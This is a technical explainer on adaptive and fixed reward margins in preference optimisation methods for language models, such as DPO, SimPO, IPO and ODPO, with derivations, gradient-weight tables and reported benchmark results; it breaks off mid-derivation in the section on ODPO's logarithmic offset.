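# Adaptive Reward Margins in Preference Optimisation

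## How preference training works and what a margin is

Preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a judge, either a person or another model, preferred. Developers usually apply it after training the model on a large body of text and fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. A margin is a number in the training loss that sets how far the model should score the preferred response above the other. Many methods use the same margin for every pair. Since 2024, several proposals have instead given each pair its own margin, called an adaptive margin, but they differ on which pairs should get larger margins.

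A preference label records which of two responses is better but not by how much, which is a reason to vary the margin between pairs. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two example pairs for the prompt "How to relieve work stress?" In the first, hiking and cycling at weekends has a reward of 0.9 and stretching during work breaks has 0.8. In the second, sharing your worries with friends or family has 0.8 and drinking more alcohol has 0.1. Both pairs get the same form of label, although the first is nearly a tie and the second is an easy call.

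### From comparisons to a loss

The usual link between quality and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

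The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two rewards, it gives 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Adding ten points to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged because their difference stays the same.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labels. Then they train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it was before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probability distribution over responses differs from the reference model's.

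Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the RLHF objective: the best possible policy has an exact formula. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. Then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

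where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt and share the same Z, so it cancels out of the difference, and the difference is all that Bradley-Terry needs. What remains, β log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], is the implicit reward. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the DPO loss on one pair is

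−log σ( β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ).

The whole expression inside σ is the implicit gap, Δ. Training lowers the loss by raising Δ, that is, by making the preferred response more probable, relative to its rival, than it was under the reference model. (Both probabilities can fall along the way, as long as the rival's falls faster.)

β works as an exchange rate between probability and reward. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. To reach Δ = 3 with β = 0.1, the difference between the two log-probabilities has to move 30 units from where the reference model had it. With β = 0.5 it has to move 6. A low β therefore lets the policy travel a long way before the loss flattens out. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a method with one fixed margin for every pair, measured the drift directly: the KL divergence from the reference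 model fell as β rose, for DPO more steeply than for their own method. On a Mistral 7B base model the smaller β also gave better benchmark results in spite of the extra drift. Their guess is that a weak reference model is not worth staying close to.

### Three quantities called "the margin"

Researchers use the word "margin" for at least three different numbers, and two of them often go by the same phrase, "reward margin".

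The score gap is the difference in quality between the two responses according to an outside judge, such as human raters or a reward model. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), GPT-4 supplied the score gap by grading how strongly the chosen response beat the rejected one. Training the policy does not change this number. A small score gap makes a pair hard to learn because a modest estimation error can reverse the order. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this by re-spacing a set of scores evenly by rank, which keeps the order and makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Learning from the re-spaced scores gave higher accuracy, especially with little data, and the advantage was greatest on the pairs with the smallest gaps.

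The implicit gap Δ is computed from the policy, so it changes with every update. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) labels this expression "reward margin" in the DPO loss.

The target margin γ is a number that the designer of the loss picks or computes by a rule, then subtracts from the implicit gap. Meng and colleagues call it the "target reward margin".

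"Give more weight to pairs with a large margin" could mean any of three instructions, which conflict in practice. According to *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), earlier work had found benefits in favouring pairs with a large score gap and also in favouring pairs with a small implicit gap. A pair with a large gap of both kinds is therefore good training data by the first rule and poor data by the second, and the paper gives an example from a commonly used dataset. *Less is More* (2025) reports a similar divergence between gaps from an external reward function and gaps from a DPO-trained policy. It handles this cautiously, by giving a pair lower priority if either gap is low.

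### What the target margin does to an update

The three quantities meet in one general loss:

−log σ(Δ − γ).

If γ is zero and the reward is DPO's implicit reward, the loss is the same as DPO's. An adaptive margin lets γ vary from pair to pair. Some proposals compute it from the score gap and others from the implicit gap.

How hard a single pair pulls on the policy follows from the slope of this loss. The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), which is the same as σ(−u). Put u = Δ − γ, and the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −σ(γ − Δ). For DPO's reward the chain rule then gives the full gradient:

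−β · σ(γ − Δ) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

The square bracket sets the direction: up for the preferred response, down for the other. The factor σ(γ − Δ) is the gradient weight, and it lies between 0 and 1. (The formula treats γ as a constant during the update. If a method computes γ from the current policy and lets gradients flow through it, there is an extra term.)

| Implicit gap Δ | Weight with γ = 0 | Weight with γ = 1 |
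|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

At Δ = −3, the policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order and the weight is already close to its maximum, so a margin of 1 adds almost nothing. At Δ = 0, the margin raises the weight by nearly half. At Δ = 3, where the policy already separates the two responses well, the margin more than doubles the weight, though from a very low value.

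The last row matters because optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, and Adam, which Meng and colleagues used, rescale the overall size of the gradient, so the relative weights of pairs matter more than their absolute weights. With no margin, a pair at Δ = 0 gets about ten times the weight of a pair at Δ = 3, but with γ = 1 on both, it gets only about six times the weight. A margin common to all pairs therefore shifts relative weight towards pairs that the policy has already learned.

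A pair still affects training after Δ reaches γ. Its weight is 0.50 at that point and falls gradually as Δ increases further. Some older losses do have a cut-off. SLiC-HF, one of the methods Meng and colleagues compared, uses a ranking term that drops to exactly zero once the gap between log-probabilities passes a threshold.

Training can fail without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler objective that raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other without weighting, and the resulting model replied to a Reddit post by repeating the word "when". But the weight can also be large when the label is wrong. In one pair from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, the annotating reward model had marked the wrong answer as preferred. The policy's implicit reward was −8.9 for that answer and −3.4 for the correct one, so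 Δ = −5.5 and, with γ = 0, the weight is 0.996. Training on this pair pushes the policy towards the wrong answer with nearly the maximum weight. The weight doesn't distinguish a policy's error from a labelling error, and much of the disagreement over adaptive margins is about which of the two a designer worries about more.

### The margin already inside DPO

DPO has no γ in its formula, but regrouping the terms uncovers one. Collect what belongs to the policy and what belongs to the reference model:

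Δ = β[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − β[log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)].

If we count only the policy's own log-probabilities as reward, the second half of the line, which is β times the reference model's log-probability difference, takes the place of γ in the general loss. It is therefore the target margin for each pair. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) writes DPO in this form, which doesn't change the training.

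The reference term, treated as a margin, is positive when the reference model already gives the preferred response the higher probability, and negative when the rejected response has the higher probability. Negative values are common. Chen and colleagues tested reference models from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B on standard preference datasets and found that they seldom rank the responses well. Length is part of the reason. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses tend to get lower totals, and preferred responses are usually longer. Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses barely improved the rankings, which is unsurprising because that training includes no comparison between the two responses.

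A negative margin can leave DPO with little gradient to correct a wrongly ranked pair. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −90 and the other −50. The built-in margin is then 0.1 × (−40) = −4. If training narrows the policy's own difference from −40 to −10, that difference is 0.1 × (−10) = −1 in reward units. This exceeds the margin by −1 − (−4) = 3, so the gradient weight falls to 0.05. The weight is this small because the policy has improved greatly on the reference model, even though it still gives the worse response about 22,000 times the probability of the better one.

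Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of the point. Suppose that a share α of raters prefer y_w, that their preferences follow Bradley-Terry, and that training reaches the exact optimum. The final probability ratio between the two responses is then

π(y_w) / π(y_l) = [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

If 60% of raters prefer one response and β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies that response's probability relative to the other's by about 58, or 4 units of log-probability. If the reference model favours the other response by more than that, the trained model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. At β = 0.5, the factor is only 2.25.

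In this formula, α represents the strength of the preference, and the reference term does not contribute to it. α is usually missing because, as Chen and colleagues note, the vast majority of datasets either had a single rater or were released with only the majority label. With one label per pair, the loss treats a 60–40 preference the same as a unanimous one.

The reference term comes from the KL penalty and is meant to hold the policy near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues never meant it as a margin, so it would be unfair to call it a badly designed one. It also doesn't weight any pair more than another at the first update, because the policy and reference are then the same model and every pair has Δ = 0 and a weight of 0.50. Still, several groups treat it as something to replace. Deng and colleagues object that it isn't always positive and doesn't depend on whether the policy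 currently ranks the pair correctly. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute SimPO's robustness to noisy pairs partly to its use of a constant in place of the reference term.

### How researchers test the results

Most comparisons between these methods use three benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the trained model's answer to each question with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, to produce a win rate. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, many of them technical, and uses an older GPT-4 as the baseline. The version that Meng and colleagues used has no length correction, and they suspect that it favours long answers because the one method that sometimes beat theirs on it wrote responses about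 50% longer. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

MT-Bench scores barely differ between the methods. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in nine ways, the average MT-Bench scores given by GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 6.7 to 7.0, while the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. Small differences on AlpacaEval 2 are also somewhat unreliable, since they report a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.3 points for the win rates of their Mistral models.

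Some evidence suggests that a model can stand in for human judges. In Rafailov and colleagues' study of Reddit summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people in 67% to 70% of comparisons involving DPO, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time. But GPT-4's judgements depended on the wording of its instructions. Asking it to also consider conciseness raised DPO's win rate from 47% to 54%, compared with 58% from human judges.

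Ranking accuracy, which can be computed without a judge, is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, with or without a correction for length. It differs from reward accuracy, which uses the implicit reward and so, in DPO, depends on the reference model. The two can differ widely. Meng and colleagues found that, of the training pairs DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the policy's average log-probability per token ranked almost half incorrectly. Chen and colleagues measured four widely used chat models on one validation set and got ranking accuracies of 53% to 54% with length correction and 40% to 42% without. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate while the policy was close to the reference model, but the two moved in opposite directions once the policy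 had drifted too far.

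## One fixed margin for every pair: SimPO

SimPO removes the reference model from DPO and subtracts a constant in its place. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and several adaptive methods, AlphaDPO and γ-PO among them, keep most of its loss and let the constant vary. The loss on one pair is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The implicit reward is therefore β times the average log-probability per token, and γ is a positive number that the developer picks before training. The developer no longer has to run a frozen model alongside the policy, which in their tests cut training time by roughly 20% and GPU memory by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO.

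Averaging log-probabilities over tokens keeps response length from dominating the comparison. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and the other has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −180 and −100, so a loss built on totals would be large and would push the policy hard towards the longer response. The averages put the preferred response slightly ahead, and with β = 2 the implicit gap is 0.2. In DPO, the reference model gives some protection against this problem because its totals also fall with length. SimPO has no reference model and relies on averaging alone. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced long, repetitive text.

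Dividing γ by β gives the margin as a difference in average log-probability per token. SimPO uses β = 2 and γ = 1.6 for the Mistral 7B base model, so Δ reaches γ when the two averages differ by 0.8. The tokens of the preferred response are then, on geometric average, 2.2 times as probable as those of the other. For two 200-token responses, this is a difference of 160 in total log-probability.

DPO's built-in margin follows from its KL penalty, but γ has no such derivation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) recovers the core of SimPO by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives every response the same probability, so the reference term cancels within a pair. The paper then adds the length correction and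 γ by hand, and describes both as empirical modifications. Meng and colleagues introduced γ by analogy with classifiers, where a larger margin between classes often improves performance on new data. They also note that statisticians call the same term a home advantage. It gives the home team a head start in a Bradley-Terry model of sports results, and SimPO gives that head start to the rejected response.

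### What the margin adds to SimPO

Meng and colleagues tested each part of the method on two versions of Mistral 7B. For the base version, they started from their own fine-tuned model and trained it on an existing preference dataset. For the Instruct version, they started from the publicly released chat model and trained it on its own responses, ranked by a small reward model. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

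| Training loss | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO with tuned γ | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with a constant γ added | 15.2 | 23.0 |

On the base model, the margin accounts for 4.7 of the 6.4 points by which SimPO beats DPO. On the Instruct model, it accounts for 1.2 of 5.3, which is within one standard deviation of the win rate. The tuning helps explain this difference, because γ was 1.6 for the base model but only 0.3 for the Instruct model, so setting it to zero was a much smaller change for the Instruct model. On both models, the averaging matters more than the margin.

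Adding a constant margin to DPO did not improve the base model and made the Instruct model worse. Meng and colleagues think this is because DPO already has a margin for each pair through the reference model. That guess is plausible, but algebraically, a constant can still be added to a margin that varies.

The SimPO paper also trained models with a range of values of γ and compared their win rates with their ranking accuracy on held-out pairs. (In SimPO, length-corrected ranking accuracy is the same as reward accuracy, because the reward is the average log-probability.) As γ increased, accuracy kept rising, but the win rate rose and then fell. For the base model, the tuned value of 1.6 was also the largest in the hyperparameter search, so the win rate probably peaks near that value or somewhat above it. Beyond the peak, a larger margin still teaches the policy to order more pairs correctly,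 but the policy writes worse answers.

A side effect of the larger margins may explain the fall. As γ rose, the implicit gaps spread over a wider range and the average log-probability of the preferred responses went down. The loss allows this because it rewards only the difference between the two responses. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the preferences and keeping sensible probabilities for text, and leave it for later work.

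### IPO penalises overshooting

IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, also uses one constant for every pair but treats it as an exact target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define its loss, up to a constant factor, as

( h − 1/(2τ) )²,

where h is DPO's implicit gap before multiplication by β, and τ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model, much as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5. A pair at h = 0 gets a push in proportion to its distance from the target. At h = 5 the push is zero, and at h = 10 the loss pulls the two responses back together as hard as it first pushed them apart. SimPO's logistic loss has no such turning point. With γ = 1, the gradient weight is 0.018 at Δ = 5 and about 0.0001 at Δ = 10, which is tiny but still positive.

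Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted a finite target because Bradley-Terry can only fit a unanimous preference with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's optimal policy then gives the rejected response zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. IPO's optimum stays finite. With two responses, a reference model that gives each 50%, and a unanimous preference, they show that IPO gives the preferred response a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and over 99% at τ = 0.1. When they trained both methods on three possible responses with one label for each pair, DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every τ, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise credits the squared loss with keeping the policy near the reference model, which minimising DPO's loss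 on a finite dataset does not do.

These were toy problems with no language model in them, and IPO's restraint also has a drawback. IPO measures its gap relative to the reference model, so the policy's final log-probability difference is the reference model's difference plus 1/(2τ). Chen and colleagues point out that IPO can therefore rank every pair correctly only if this constant is large enough to overcome the reference model's largest error. In the earlier example, the reference model puts the preferred response 40 units of log-probability below the other, so the constant must exceed 40 and τ must be below 0.0125. Of the four values of τ that Meng and colleagues tried for IPO, only 0.01 is small enough.

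In their comparison, IPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3 to 6.5 points below DPO's on all four starting models, and further below SimPO's. The comparison with DPO is fairer, since IPO and DPO measure the same gap from the same reference model. It gives little support to the idea that an exact target improves chat responses, although IPO beat DPO on Arena-Hard with the Llama 3 base model.

### A constant margin with many labels per pair

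Take three pairs in which 55%, 75% and 95% of raters prefer the same response, and suppose that a great many raters label each one. Write p for that share. A label in the minority swaps the roles of the two responses, so for that label the implicit gap is −Δ. The average loss on the pair is

−p log σ(Δ − γ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − γ).

Setting the slope with respect to Δ to zero gives a balance between the two groups of labels:

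p · σ(γ − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(γ + Δ).

Substituting the formula for σ turns this into a quadratic equation in e^Δ. Its positive solution is

e^Δ = [ (2p − 1) + √( (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2γ) ) ] / [ 2(1 − p)e^(−γ) ].

When γ = 0, the square root equals 1 and the answer reduces to Δ = log[p/(1 − p)], the gap Bradley-Terry assigns to a preference of strength p. Raising γ to 1 widens this gap.

| Share preferring the response (p) | Fitted gap, γ = 0 | Fitted gap, γ = 1 | Preference implied by the gap at γ = 1 |
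|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 98% |

The margin inflates the fitted gaps, so reading them as Bradley-Terry rewards overstates how strongly people prefer the better response. For example, 75% agreement becomes 86%. The margin doesn't guarantee a gap of at least 1, however. The pair with 55% agreement settles at 0.37, because the margin also applies in the opposite direction for the 45% of labels that disagree.

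The margin widens the clear pair's gap most in absolute terms, by 0.96 compared with 0.17 for the near tie, and this gain approaches γ as p approaches 1. In relative terms, it widens the near tie's gap most, by about 85% compared with about 32% for the clear pair.

The same calculation for IPO gives h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), so the three pairs end up at 10%, 50% and 90% of the target. IPO therefore separates near ties less than clear pairs, provided the data include the disagreement.

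### With one label per pair

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed share is always 1 and the second term of the loss vanishes. The remaining term, −log σ(Δ − γ), keeps falling as Δ grows, so there is no finite optimum with or without a margin. A few extra labels don't reliably fix this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks unanimous in a small sample. With three independent labels, this happens 51% of the time.

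A margin can then only matter through the course of training. As an idealised case, imagine training one pair by itself, with Δ starting at zero and rising at a rate equal to the gradient weight. The time it takes to reach a gap of Δ is

Δ + e^(−γ)(e^Δ − 1).

The gap reaches 3 after 22 units of time with γ = 0 and after 10 units with γ = 1. At 10 units, the run without a margin has a gap of about 2.2. Much later in training, the gap is close to γ plus the logarithm of the elapsed time, so a margin of 1 has about the same effect as training 2.7 times as long.

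In real training, unlike in this sketch, thousands of pairs share the same weights and the optimiser rescales the updates. Similar pairs with conflicting labels may also act like repeated labels on one pair, which would bring back something like the finite optimum, though it's hard to know to what extent. Still, the sketch suggests that γ acts more like a setting for how hard to train than like a required separation. If so, its effect should depend heavily on the learning rate.

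### The case against a constant

A constant margin doesn't account for how much better the preferred response is. The two work-stress pairs from Sun and colleagues would get the same γ, although one score gap is seven times the other. Labels are also least reliable for near ties. If 55% of raters prefer a response, a single label favours the other response 45% of the time, against 5% for the clearest of the three pairs above. SimPO uses the same target margin in both cases. The same objection applies to IPO when each pair has a single label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO's uniform target as amplifying the training signal on pairs with a small score gap and damping it on pairs with a large one.

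A constant margin also keeps widening the reward gap on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. In SimPO, unlike DPO, the starting gap depends on the model, so some pairs can begin training with Δ above γ. The loss still widens the gap on these pairs, more so when γ is large. Deng and colleagues designed AMaPO largely to address this problem. The problem is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that the probabilities of preferred responses fall at high γ, though they didn't attribute this to pairs that were already ranked correctly.

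There is a practical problem as well, which is that nobody knows the right constant in advance. These are the values that Meng and colleagues chose after tuning:

| Starting model | β | γ | Separation asked for per token (γ/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, new labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

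The two Mistral values are at opposite ends of the search range and differ nearly sevenfold per token. In the last row, the starting model is the same, but a stronger reward model chose the preferred and rejected responses. The separation per token fell by almost half, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. That gain is about twice what the margin contributed on Mistral base, although β and γ were also retuned. The SimPO paper lists the need to tune γ by hand as a limitation and suggests that later work find γ automatically.

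Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, argue that the best γ depends on how far apart the responses in a dataset already are. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with γ set to 6, 3 and 1. The win rates were 3.2%, 46.9% and 49.5% on data with small gaps, and 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2% on data with large gaps. But they used β = 2 on the small-gap data and β = 10 on the large-gap data, so the same γ set different margins per token. With γ = 6, the margin was 3 on the small-gap data, which means a twentyfold ratio of token probabilities, and only 0.6 on the large-gap data. The small-gap run with γ = 1 had a similar margin of 0.5, and its win rate did not collapse. The collapse at γ = 6 could therefore come from an excessively large margin and have little to do with the type of data.

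Their point about β is stronger. Since β multiplies the gap inside the logistic function, a high value makes the gradient weight on well-separated pairs shrink sooner. Leaving γ aside, at a per-token gap of 0.5 the weight is 0.08 with β = 5 and 0.007 with β = 10. Raising β while keeping γ/β fixed moves SimPO towards a loss with a hard cut-off, so the complaint about endless pushing is partly about low values of β.

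Fan and colleagues replace both settings with a single number, ξ. They divide the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum, which gives a ratio between −1 and 1. For averages of −1.0 and −1.5, the ratio is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The loss is a squared distance from ξ, as in IPO, but it penalises ratios above ξ only weakly. They set ξ from the distribution of ratios before training, at the 90th to 95th percentile for small-gap data and higher for large-gap data. This makes ξ easier to choose, but every pair in the dataset still gets the same value.

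A constant margin needs no outside judge or reference model, so their errors can't affect it. An adaptive margin is better only if the benefit of treating pairs differently outweighs the harm from sometimes misjudging them.

### Margins and overoptimisation in a small model

Çağatan and Akgün tested how γ interacts with the learning rate. They used SimPO to train Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. They chose a weak model and a fairly easy task because they expected overoptimisation to show up there.

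At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every margin tested (γ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2). Larger margins made things worse, and the log-probabilities of the responses fell to extreme lows. But the run with γ = 0 also failed, so the margin can't be the root cause. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO did much better with margins from 0 to 1, and a suitable margin helped. This is roughly what one would expect if γ mostly controls how hard training pushes the model, since a high learning rate and a large margin would then both push it too far. Each setting was run only once, so small differences between margins mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain all five failures at the higher rate.

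Çağatan and Akgün conclude that stability depends on the combination of learning rate, margin and model strength. They argue that a margin helps when updates are gradual and the task is hard enough for the model that it still has something useful to learn; otherwise, the policy achieves the required separation by distorting its probabilities. They doubt that a finite target solves this problem, citing later experiments by Rafailov and colleagues in which IPO degraded much as DPO did once the policy had moved far from the reference model.

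Stronger models tolerate higher learning rates, up to a point. Meng and colleagues got their best chat results for Llama 3 8B Instruct at the same rate of 10⁻⁶, with a length-controlled win rate of 53.7%. But the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. Halving the learning rate gave a win rate of 44.6% and kept the mathematics score at 77.0%. With Gemma 2 9B, the learning rate made little difference to either score. If a margin is tuned only on chat benchmarks, this kind of damage could go unnoticed.

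Çağatan and Akgün also blame the constant margin for treating all pairs as equally difficult. They suggest that DPO's reference model may adapt the margin, making it smaller for easy pairs and larger for hard ones. Their evidence is that the reference model's log-probability differences stayed in a narrow range during DPO training, much like a fixed margin. But they plotted averages over batches, which would hide most of the variation between pairs. The direction they suggest is also doubtful, because DPO's built-in margin is larger for pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. If hard pairs are the ones the reference model gets wrong, DPO gives them smaller margins than easy pairs.

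## Margins set by graded scores: DPO with an offset

If a judge can grade how much better the preferred response is, the grade can set the margin. Meta's researchers did this for a reward model in *Llama 2* (2023), their report on a family of open chat models. Annotators picked the better of two responses and marked it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, a category that included "unsure". The researchers turned each mark into a target margin γ in the general loss −log σ(Δ − γ), where Δ is the difference between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model.

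The experiments used one set of small margins and one set of large margins. The figures are percentage accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons, grouped by the annotators' rating.

| Margins, from clearest pairs to near ties | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
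| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins helped most on the clearest pairs, by up to 1.6 points, and raised average accuracy by half a point at most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of annotation, so the standard error of an average is at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three reward models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all three were tested on the same pairs. The large margins slightly reduced accuracy on near ties. Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on clear pairs matters most for the final chat model. If they are right, the gain on clear pairs is worth the loss on near ties.

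Part of this pattern may come from weighting alone. Early in training, the reward model scores most responses about equally, so Δ is near zero and the gradient weight is σ(γ). With no margin, every pair would then have a weight of 0.50. The large margins instead give weights of 0.95, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, so near ties lose about half of their relative influence.

The margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. Meta's researchers flagged this because PPO, one of the reinforcement learning algorithms they used to train the chat model, can be sensitive to such shifts. They dropped the margin for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One possible reason, based on the Llama 2 data, is that annotators marked a growing share of pairs as near ties as the chat models improved,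 and those pairs had a margin of zero anyway. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), using preference strength in training has not become standard practice.

A grade can also multiply the loss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares this with using the grade as a margin, giving example values for a strong preference, graded 3. If the reward model scores the preferred response 3 units below the other, the plain loss is 3.05, the loss with a margin of 3 is 6.00, and the plain loss multiplied by 3 is 9.15. If the model already scores it 3 units above, the margin loss is still 0.69, but the multiplied loss is only 0.15. Multiplying therefore concentrates training on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, while a margin keeps training it to widen the gap in pairs it already gets right. The paper adds that annotation errors are more common among slight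 preferences, which have less influence under the multiplied loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the multiplied loss for its reward models because the earlier work found it better than both the plain loss and the margin loss.

### Margins without human grades

Human grades are expensive. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* instead used GPT-4 to grade part of HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, in four categories much like Meta's. Training with the resulting margins raised a reward model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set.

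The same paper then tests a method that needs no grades. In each batch, the method computes the average gap between the reward model's own scores and uses it as the margin for every pair whose gap is below that average. The other pairs get no margin. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. The largest gain, 6.3 points, was for the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, on HH. For the largest, a 7B Llama model, the gains ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 points.

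This rule favours pairs that the model separates least, whereas Meta's favours pairs that people find easiest to separate. Both produce similar gains in models of several billion parameters, so it is hard to attribute Meta's improvement to the grades themselves, although the two studies used different data.

A more accurate reward model can also be overoptimised. When the researchers generated N responses from a policy and kept the one with the highest reward, the win rate peaked at N = 64 with the 410-million-parameter reward model and at N = 8 with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. At larger N, the win rate stayed flat or fell slightly.

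### The offset in DPO

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the graded margin into DPO. Their method, ODPO, minimises −log σ(Δ − γ) with DPO's implicit gap Δ and

γ = α · f(score gap).

In ODPO, γ is called the offset. The function f increases with the score gap, and α, which the developer sets, scales the offset. At α = 0 the method is plain DPO. The score gap can come from human ratings or from a classifier, and once the scores exist, ODPO takes no longer to train than DPO. For the two work-stress pairs, with score gaps of 0.1 and 0.7, setting α = 1 and using the identity function for f would give gradient weights of 0.52 and 0.67 at the first update, compared with 0.50 for both pairs under DPO.

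Amini and colleagues justify the offset with a model of noisy rewards. The model adds independent Gumbel noise to the implicit reward of each response, and a judge picks the response with the higher noisy reward. The difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, so the preferred response wins with probability σ(Δ), as in Bradley-Terry. The probability that its noisy reward is higher by more than γ is σ(Δ − γ), which ODPO maximises.

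The mathematics is correct, but the step from "wins" to "wins by more than γ" is a modelling choice. ODPO uses the probability that the reward difference exceeds γ, which keeps rising with Δ. If the score gap instead measured the actual difference between the two noisy rewards, the likelihood would be the logistic density at γ, which is σ(Δ − γ) · σ(γ − Δ). This peaks at Δ = γ, so training on it would give each pair its own exact target, much as IPO sets a single target for all pairs.

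*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* also relates ODPO to the softmax margin, an older technique that penalises mistakes with a higher cost more heavily. These costs can't be negative, so the two losses agree only when γ is zero or more. In the paper's experiments γ is often negative, because f is the logarithm.

### What the logarithm does

The logarithm of a score gap below 1 is negative. Write g for the score gap and set α = 1, as Amini and colleagues did in their main experiments. The loss then simplifies to

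log(1 + g · e^(−Δ)),

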